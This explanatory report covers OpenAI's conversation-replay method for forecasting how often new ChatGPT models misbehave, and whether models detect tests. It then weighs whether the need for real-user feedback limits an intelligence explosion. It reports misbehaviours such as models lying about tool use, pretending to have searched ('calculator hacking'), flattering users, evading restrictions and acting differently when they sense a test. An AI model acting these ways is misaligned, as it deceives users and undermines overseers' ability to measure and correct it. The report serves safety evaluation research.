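OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let the company use their data to improve its models. OpenAI left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts may not hold for those.

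### How accurate the forecasts were

For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They registered their first forecasts before the release, then improved the method and revised the forecasts afterwards. They hadn't yet looked at the real rates when they made the revisions, so the test was still blind. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The table shows a selection of results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

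| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

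In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast for this fault was too low by a factor of 21. It implied that the fault would almost disappear, but the fault became three times as common. Across all the models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

OpenAI's best-known result is that replay correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%) over three releases. These cases include only types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and that OpenAI also covers with its "challenging prompts", a set of difficult messages from real users. Using those prompts gave the right direction in 7 of the 13 cases (54%). Across all kinds of misbehaviour, replay was right in 84% of the cases with a large change.

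Three of the six errors from the challenging prompts concerned extremist content. In that category, the prompts drew no unsafe answers from any of the models, so they couldn't indicate a direction. In the other ten cases, the challenging prompts were right seven times and replay was right nine times. Replay's advantage is therefore real, but it partly reflects a single category, and ten cases are too few to estimate its size elsewhere.

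A stricter test compares replay's forecasts with the assumption that nothing changes, which for GPT-5.4 meant predicting GPT-5.2's real rate in each category. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). An earlier version of this analysis gave a more favourable result (p = 0.20), but it contained a transcription error in the old rate for made-up facts. The score gives most weight to common problems, and three categories largely decided it. Replay's forecasts were much better for lying about tools, and much worse for made-up facts and calculator hacking.

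Replay was more useful for categories whose rates changed substantially. It was more accurate than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about the large changes, but before release nobody knows which categories will have them. A forecast of a large change could therefore be a real warning or an error in the method.

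Evidence that replaying conversations can reveal unknown faults is also limited. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before that model's release. It was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period, so the evidence is a single retrospective success with a fairly common fault.

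The comparison also depends on the grader. If the grader misses half the cases in both the replay and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though the predicted and measured rates are both too low. Some graders use the model's written reasoning to judge its intent, which won't work if future models show less of their reasoning.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the real product closely enough, or because people's conversations have changed since the developer collected them. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If the replay were perfect, this would give the same rates as real use, so any difference comes from the replay environment. They then compared GPT-5.4's answers in this replay with its answers when replaying GPT-5.2's conversations. Both replays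 use the same model and environment, so the difference comes from the mix of conversations.

The two errors can partly cancel. Suppose a fault occurs 20 times per 100,000 answers in real use. A replay of the new model's own conversations gives 10, and a replay of the old model's conversations gives 15. The environment makes the forecast too low by a factor of 2, but using the old conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5, so the final forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.33.

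For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the replay software and the software that runs ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be better, but they have not yet published a test that shows this.

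Using more recent conversations may also help. The GPT-5.2 sample ended on 31 January 2026, almost six weeks before the researchers began measuring GPT-5.4's real behaviour. For a typical category, rates varied more from week to week with the same model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI's changes to the system prompt.

### Whether models can tell a replay from real use

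A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify full records of the model's work as real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment and for any reasoning about how it was being overseen.

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Ordinary evaluations |
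|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classified it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | Up to 26.8% |
| Reasoning about oversight | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The ordinary evaluations were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions. Replays looked almost exactly like real use, which is one of the method's clearest advantages. But in this experiment GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier answers come from another model, and a future model might detect that it didn't write them.

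Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about oversight respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. An ordinary evaluation can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Replaying work that uses tools

Replay is harder when the model acts on other systems. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and websites that may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to predict.

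OpenAI's solution is to have another language model write the results that the tools would have returned. OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions, in which GPT-5.4 had done the original work. GPT-5.5 redid the last part of each session while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. To make the results realistic, the simulator was given the original session's record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only access to network services. It could run some commands on the copied code instead of guessing the result.

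A third model, also based on GPT-5.4, then received the real and simulated versions of each session and had to identify the real one. It chose the simulated version as the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% with all of it, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. However, because the judge and the simulator were based on the same model, the judge may have missed differences that another model might detect.

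When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour were similar to those in real use. This suggests that the simulated tools work well, but it was an easy test, because the record of the original session is most useful when the model makes the same calls again. A new model may make calls its predecessor never did, and the record is then less useful for simulating the results.

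### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Independent researchers can replay public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of ChatGPT's private logs, which they can't use. Williams and colleagues did this with 100,000 conversations for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable to decide a close case.

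Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. Although about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages, replaying them produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use. WildChat predicted six kinds of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks much less accurately, with errors that Sheahan and Carroll say were about 37 times larger than elsewhere. However, they also report an average error of only 3.6 for eight categories that include these six. They must have calculated the two figures differently, so the size of the gap is unclear.

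Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error across the eight categories from 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

With WildChat, outsiders can compare models from different companies on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll did this for 15 models from four laboratories, though with an OpenAI model as the judge. But outsiders can't check on their own whether the resulting rates are right. We know how far off the forecasts based on WildChat were for OpenAI's models only because OpenAI compared them with its private data. Other companies would have to publish similar comparisons before anyone could rely on WildChat rates for their models.

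### What developers can't learn from a replay

The biggest gap in replay is the user's reaction to the new answer. If the old model's answer annoyed someone, their complaint is in the log, but it isn't evidence about the new answer. Replay can't show whether people would accept a suggestion, ask a follow-up question or come back the next day. A developer could have a simulator write the user's next message, but the result would then depend on how realistic the simulator is.

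Harm that builds up over a conversation is also hard to study by replay, because the new model writes only the last answer, even in a long conversation. Suppose a new model would gradually encourage a user's delusion over 50 answers. In a replay, the first 49 come from the old model, which may have kept the user calm, so the replay doesn't reproduce the situation the new model would have created. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but those forecasts concerned faults that a grader can recognise in a single answer.

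Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model didn't have. Before Claude could operate a computer, for example, its logs contained no requests to do so. Using the most recent conversations doesn't solve this problem, because new uses begin after the release.

Finally, replay misses very rare events. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a product with 100 million messages a day, a fault at that rate would still produce 500 cases a day. A larger replay would lower the limit but require more computing. Developers could also replay more of the conversations that seem likely to cause trouble and correct the estimate for the oversampling, but they would have to know which conversations to pick.

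### Would replay have caught the sycophantic update?

Replay could probably have revealed the flattery in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, but only if OpenAI had measured it. The flattery was common and visible in single answers, unlike the faults that replay misses. Suppose 5% of the old model's answers and 8% of the new model's were flattering. By the formula for A/B tests, about 1,100 answers from each model would be enough to detect the difference, and a replay could produce them without new users.

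The 20 categories from 2026 would not have been enough, because they don't include sycophancy. The closest category is encouraging emotional reliance, and the forecast for GPT-5.4 in that category was a third of the real rate. The automated audit might have noticed the flattery without a category for it, but its one known success involved a different kind of fault.

OpenAI would have needed a grader designed to detect praise of bad ideas, agreement with false claims and encouragement of impulsive decisions. A general quality judge might not have been enough, since Landesberg and Narayan warn that cheap automated judges can give sycophantic answers high scores. The replay should also have included ChatGPT's saved memories of each user, since memory made the flattery worse in some cases.

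Comparing the update only with the version already in service would have understated the problem, because that version was itself too flattering, according to Altman. Replay makes it easy to add older versions, since any model the company has kept can answer the same messages. OpenAI could have given the same few thousand conversations to the versions from January, March and April to see whether flattery was increasing.

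Even with such a measurement, OpenAI would have had to decide how much flattery was too much, and the replay couldn't have shown how much harm an increase would do.

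## Which parts of AI progress need real users, and what the wait costs

Neither simulated users nor replayed conversations show how real people react to a new model's answers. How much this slows AI progress depends on how often developers need to know that reaction. For many goals, they can use a computer or hire a specialist to check whether a model has improved.

### What can check an improvement

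| What the developer wants to improve | What can check it | Where the time goes |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, code with tests | A computer | Running the check, for seconds to hours |
| Legal briefs, financial models, security work | A specialist | Finding specialists and waiting for their verdict, for hours to weeks |
| Tone, effort, everyday usefulness | Many users | Reaching enough users, for hours to weeks |
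| Trust, dependence, effects on friendships | The same users over time | Waiting for the effect, for weeks to years |

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. An AI system can therefore write many maths problems, keep those whose answers check out, and turn them into training data, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. When the model began to solve most of its training problems, the company selected and created harder ones during the run, and no user had to see any of this work.

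But automatic checks can be too lenient. Reed points out in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems. If that share stayed the same, raising the benchmark score from 60% to 80% would raise usable solutions from about 30% to 40% of problems. If the model had only learned to satisfy the graders, usable solutions might not increase at all.

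Specialists can catch such mistakes, but they are few and work at human speed. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, told Transformer that tasks about resisting manipulation by hackers need expert attackers, and that companies can hire only so many good ones. Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, cites reports that OpenAI paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. A company can buy more of this work until it runs out of experts, and it doesn't have to wait for events in the experts' lives.

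Developers need real users to find out what people like working with. Cursor says it improved Composer 2.5's communication style and effort calibration, or how much work the model puts into a task. The company says existing benchmarks don't capture these qualities well, although they matter in real use. This is a developer's description of its own product, not a measurement, but the difficulty is easy to see. Someone who wants one variable renamed may be annoyed if the model reorganises the whole file, even if every test still passes.

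Effects on trust and dependence remain the slowest to check, as the gradual growth of attachment in Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial showed.

A single product, such as an AI maths tutor, can need all four kinds of check. A computer can verify the tutor's solutions, and a teacher can judge its explanations. Developers can see within days whether pupils keep practising, but they need months of use to see whether pupils come to rely on the tutor for every problem.

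AI research depends mostly on computers and specialists. A training method that reaches the same accuracy with half the computation is better no matter who uses the model. AI companies also do this research themselves, so they can directly study where an AI researcher goes wrong. The hardest part to check may be research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running. Checking it also takes time because the experiments have to finish, but it doesn't require waiting for customers to respond.

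### What two weeks of waiting cost

Suppose a new version of a model takes 12 weeks, of which ten go into building and analysis and two into waiting for users. If AI does the ten weeks' work s times as fast, the whole cycle becomes faster by a factor of

12 / (10/s + 2)

Suppose a development cycle takes ten weeks of research and two weeks of waiting for user feedback. Making the research ten times as fast shortens the cycle to three weeks, so progress is four times as fast. Even instantaneous research would leave the two-week wait, which limits progress to six times its original speed. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same reasoning to companies that automate 95% of a process, where taste or bureaucracy in the remaining 5% can limit the overall speed. If that 5% is a share of the original time, the process can become at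 most 20 times as fast.

The next table shows the gain for different waits in a 12-week cycle.

| Time spent waiting for users | Gain if the rest is 10 times as fast | Gain if the rest is 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 8.2 | 30 | 42 |
| 1 week | 5.7 | 10.8 | 12 |
| 2 weeks | 4.0 | 5.7 | 6 |
| 4 weeks | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 8 weeks | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Faster research makes the wait more important. Cutting the user test from two weeks to one would shorten the original cycle by 8%. If everything else were ten times faster, the same cut would shorten the cycle by a third.

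These figures apply if the company tests every version with users, tests one candidate at a time, and finishes each test before starting on the next version. In practice, it can relax all three conditions.

If the company tests ten candidates at once, it gets ten results every three weeks instead of one. Each result still takes two weeks, which matters when the next idea depends on the last result. Suppose the candidates' true effects average zero with a standard deviation of one point, and the tests measure them perfectly. The best of ten candidates then improves the product by about 1.5 points, and the best of 100 by about 2.5, roughly 60% more. Ten successive rounds of ten candidates, each building on the previous round's winner, would improve it by about 15 points if the gains add up.

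The company can also start the next version before the results for the previous one arrive. If building takes one week and testing takes two, it could release a new version every week. The results for version 1 would arrive as work began on version 4, so versions 2 and 3 would probably share any fault that only users could reveal. If research were 100 times as fast as at the start, the company could build about 20 versions in those two weeks. The flattering GPT-4o updates of March and April 2025 are a smaller-scale example.

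The table compares these arrangements over 12 weeks.

| Arrangement | New versions | Results from users | Delay of each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original cycle | 1 | 1 | 2 weeks |
| Research 10 times as fast | 4 | 4 | 2 weeks |
| Same, with ten candidates per test | 4 | 40 | 2 weeks |
| Same, starting each version without waiting | 12 | 12 | 2 weeks |
| Research model that users never see | 12 | 0 | No wait |

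The last row matters most for research done by AI. A company can improve a model for its own researchers, using tasks that computers and specialists check, and adapt it for the public later. Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* says that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February but didn't release it to the public until June. The public's reaction can't delay research with the model during such a gap.

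Forecasts of very fast progress rely on this separation. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, models what happens after AI fully automates AI research while computing power stays fixed. They assume that the efficiency of AI software has recently doubled every three months, and their median estimate is that automation would at first make these doublings eight times as fast. Each would then take about 11 days, less time than a two-week user test. The model contains no user tests, and it explicitly excludes pauses to understand developments, check safety or assess legal risk. Under these assumptions, they give a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and a 20% chance for more than ten years, though they put little faith in the exact numbers.

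### The case that real use is indispensable

An *intelligence explosion* is a self-reinforcing acceleration in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy organisation GovAI, accepts that AI may automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce AI that is superhuman at almost everything. He argues that a system that improved itself inside a data centre would get better mainly at its own tests. The title of his essay refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

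Reed observes that models get good at what they can practise. Developers still add many skills one at a time. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for models, describes an engineer spending a week on one environment to fix one observed failure. Reed sees no reason for models' skills to stop being uneven when AI takes over the research.

For most jobs, he thinks, companies have almost no data to train a model on. Programmers produce their work as text, but a president's biography only describes the job. Training a model on it is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A method that needs only a thousandth of the data doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist.

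Reed also doubts that developers can simulate what is missing. An automated researcher that has never seen a real restaurant succeed can't tell whether its simulated one is realistic. He borrows a second argument from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people's choices in a market produce information nobody has beforehand. Until someone offers a new product, there is no record of how people respond to it, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy.

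The reaction to GPT-4o's removal in August 2025 fits this argument, since it surprised OpenAI even though the company had records of hundreds of millions of users. But it was people who failed to predict the reaction, and a more capable AI might have predicted it from the same records.

Reed describes his own claims as bombastic. He makes an exception for programming and some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can be its own customer. He also concedes that a company could build its own factories and record the workers, though he expects this to be slow and expensive.

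*Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) starts from a similar view of current models but reaches a different conclusion. Patel gives the example of a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could train a model for that task, but another laboratory may prepare its slides differently. Every job involves many such details, which people learn as they work. Patel thought AI would need another five to ten years to match this ability, called *continual learning*.

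Once AI can learn on the job, copies of a model could work throughout the economy and combine what they learn. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Real use would then drive the acceleration, but only as fast as customers gave the model work. Patel also expects diminishing returns, because the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn much more than the next 1,000. If he is right, a company would need to place its model in many different jobs, but it wouldn't need millions of customers in each.

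In Transformer, Reed goes further and says that even to master AI research, AI needs data it lacks. That research includes running enormous computing clusters and producing the chips for them. If every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained the job aloud, Reed would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt, and further rounds that add several years. The article also mentions a case study of self-driving cars by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The chess program AlphaZero mastered the game in four hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars followed a similar path but took decades, because safety limits how quickly each version can learn on real roads.

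Most of these examples concern real-world data in general, which is broader than feedback from a model's users. For example, a developer can pay to record an engineer at work without releasing a model. Only the argument about unknown preferences depends on people responding to the new product itself.

### Forethought's reply

Tom Davidson answers objections of this kind in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). He expects AI first to reach human level at AI research, then to rapidly improve its own software, and finally to learn the other jobs in the economy. He agrees that a shortage of data could delay the first stage, partly because few records show good research taste, but his reply is mainly about the later stages.

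One objection is that past progress relied on rapidly growing amounts of data. Davidson answers that better software means reaching the same ability with less data and computing, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. He acknowledges that some new methods work well only in larger training runs, a related problem that he classes as a shortage of computing. He considers it very plausible that this could stop progress from accelerating.

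Another objection is that human experts can't supply better examples once AI surpasses them. Forethought accepts that progress would slow at that point, since AI would have to create better examples itself, for instance by thinking longer about each one. Davidson considers this possible because setting a hard task and checking the answer is easier than solving it. He also concedes that much of what forecasters count as better algorithms may have been better data, in which case forecasts like his have predicted progress that is too fast. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes tests that would separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better data.

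Davidson adds another difficulty, which he calls the *paradigm tax*. Today's models learned about current AI methods from millions of posts and programs that people wrote. A method that AI invents will have no such literature, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. AI could write a large and varied set of examples for each new method, but that takes effort and computing until better learning methods make it unnecessary.

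The last objection is that AI would need millions of examples of every job. Davidson expects the explosion to produce learning methods that need no more examples than a person does. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. He guesses that AI could learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

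Overall, he would be surprised if shortages of data more than doubled the length of the explosion. This is his judgment, not a result from a model or experiment.

Davidson mainly argues that these handicaps lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If the first step takes four months and the second takes one, making both 50% longer brings them to six months and one and a half, so progress still accelerates. A compulsory user test would instead add a fixed amount of time to each step. The table extends his example to four steps, each a quarter as long as the one before, and the last column adds half a month of waiting to each.

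| Step | No handicap | 50% longer | Half a month for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 6 months | 4.5 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 1.5 months | 1.5 months |
| 3 | 0.25 months | 0.38 months | 0.75 months |
| 4 | 0.06 months | 0.09 months | 0.56 months |

With the fixed wait, no step can take less than half a month, so the acceleration eventually stops. Davidson's conclusion depends on AI research having no step that always requires real users. The way companies check research suggests he is right, at least for better training methods. His conclusion would not hold for a product whose every improvement depended on how people felt after two weeks.

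A reader commenting on the Forethought post suggests that AI may be unable to keep accelerating its own research until it can learn from as few examples as people do, because research taste has to keep up with changing methods. Davidson's essay argues that AI could at first compensate with greater numbers, speed and constant checking, while people kept doing the parts with little data.

An intelligence explosion could also fail to happen for reasons unrelated to users. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he is right, removing every user test would still not produce an explosion. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a more favourable interpretation of the preliminary evidence and suggests that the loop could overcome diminishing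 returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

### Does skill on checkable tasks transfer?

Reed and Davidson agree that today's trained models often do poorly outside the tasks they practised, but Davidson expects the methods used to train them to apply more widely. AlphaZero's training method worked for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. Researchers developed the transformer, a network design, for text, but it also works for images and sound.

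These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but each field had its own data or exact rules. AlphaZero could practise Go because a computer can apply the rules and determine who won. No comparable rule determines whether someone will still trust a chatbot next month. The examples therefore support Davidson's point about methods but don't resolve Reed's point about missing data.

Davidson suggests developing a method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and old government computer systems. Success would be good evidence that the method could learn other digital work, but weaker evidence that it could learn to satisfy people, unless the tests involved people. Suh and colleagues' experiment gives reason for caution, because people clearly preferred the trained assistant only when it had practised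 with a simulator built from real users' messages.

Outsiders have little other evidence, because AI companies hold the data that would settle many of these questions, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out.

### How much data would better methods need?

AI could become much more efficient at learning. Davidson estimates that language models learn from 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. A teenager, by comparison, can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Davidson expects AI to match human efficiency eventually, but he isn't sure that better training alone would be enough. He also counts on models that learn while they work, practice data that AI generates from real examples, and entirely new approaches.

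An efficient learner needs fewer examples, but each example still covers only the period someone recorded. The 300 years of experience in Davidson's proposal consist of four-month pieces, which could show how a manager runs a meeting but not whether a decision made in the first week had worked out well two years later. Company archives show how some older decisions turned out, but not decisions about products that didn't exist yet. Similarly, a better learner might get more information from each chatbot user, but it couldn't observe slow effects any sooner.

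Reed's point about unknown preferences applies even to a perfect learner, but it is less of an obstacle than he suggests, because human companies also launch products without knowing those preferences. An AI that learned from a failed launch as well as a good manager does would do this part of the work about as slowly as people do. That is slow compared with an 11-day doubling, but it wouldn't prevent the AI from learning the job.

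Money can shorten only some of these delays. *A Stargate for Data* predicts that spending on data will exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. That would pay for recording a great many people at work, but it would not shorten the wait for an outcome that takes two years to appear.

Companies may also refuse to sell their data. Davidson expects them to accept high prices or agreements that keep the resulting model private, but he gives an example in which the market fails. Three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, it earns $5, and the company that held out gets $4 of that because its data is scarce. An equal share of the $9 would be $3, so each company has a reason to hold out. Davidson doesn't know how realistic this is.

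### Do users have to pay for the computing?

An AI company would need revenue from its users even if it learned nothing from them. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that sales to users have to justify the cost of training in the long run, even if investors pay for it in the meantime. It quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warns that a company buying $1 trillion worth of computing a year in 2027 would go bankrupt if its revenue then grew fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the growth came a year late.

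This makes AI research dependent on users over years, but each new research model doesn't have to wait for them. A company can earn money from an older model while its staff use a newer one internally. The explosion Davidson describes also needs no additional computing power, although someone has to pay for the existing machines, and the company can't sell computing power that it uses for research.

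Whether an AI company needs income from users therefore depends on how long the explosion lasts. Investors might fund six months of very fast research in the hope of large profits later. If progress takes five years or more, as some sceptics expect, the company will need products that people keep paying for. User tests could then affect research indirectly, because a product that users dislike brings in less money for computing.

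### Would developers wait?

The pressure to skip user tests would grow as research sped up. In the original 12-week cycle, a company that dropped its two-week test would become 1.2 times as fast. If everything else took a tenth of the time, dropping the test would make the company three times as fast. A competitor that kept testing would fall behind much sooner, while users would bear most of the harm from an untested model.

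Continual learning could add to this pressure. Dwarkesh Patel of the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that if models learn mainly from their work for customers, keeping a model internal for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, would mean losing four months of learning. He expects developers to release their best models earlier. They might also subsidise customers who allow training on their sessions and deny their best models to companies that refuse. He suggests that governments inspect models monthly or quarterly, because a model that changes every day has no clear moment between training and release when they could test it.

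Releasing a model earlier would bring users' first reactions sooner, but it would also expose more people to harms that develop slowly, before anyone had measured them. A developer that only wanted a model that was better at AI research would have less reason to release it at all. Competition could therefore lead one company to release its models too early and another to keep them secret for longer, without either waiting to see how a small group of users fared.

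OpenAI's record shows that a company may stop for some problems and not for others. It launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but it paused the model that kept getting around its restrictions after specific incidents that staff could examine. A gradual effect on users' wellbeing may not produce such clear incidents. If the company released a new version every week, the model tested in a four-week trial would be four versions old by the end. The company could still learn from the trial by keeping a holdout group on the old version, but it would have to set up that group before it knew whether there was any effect to find.
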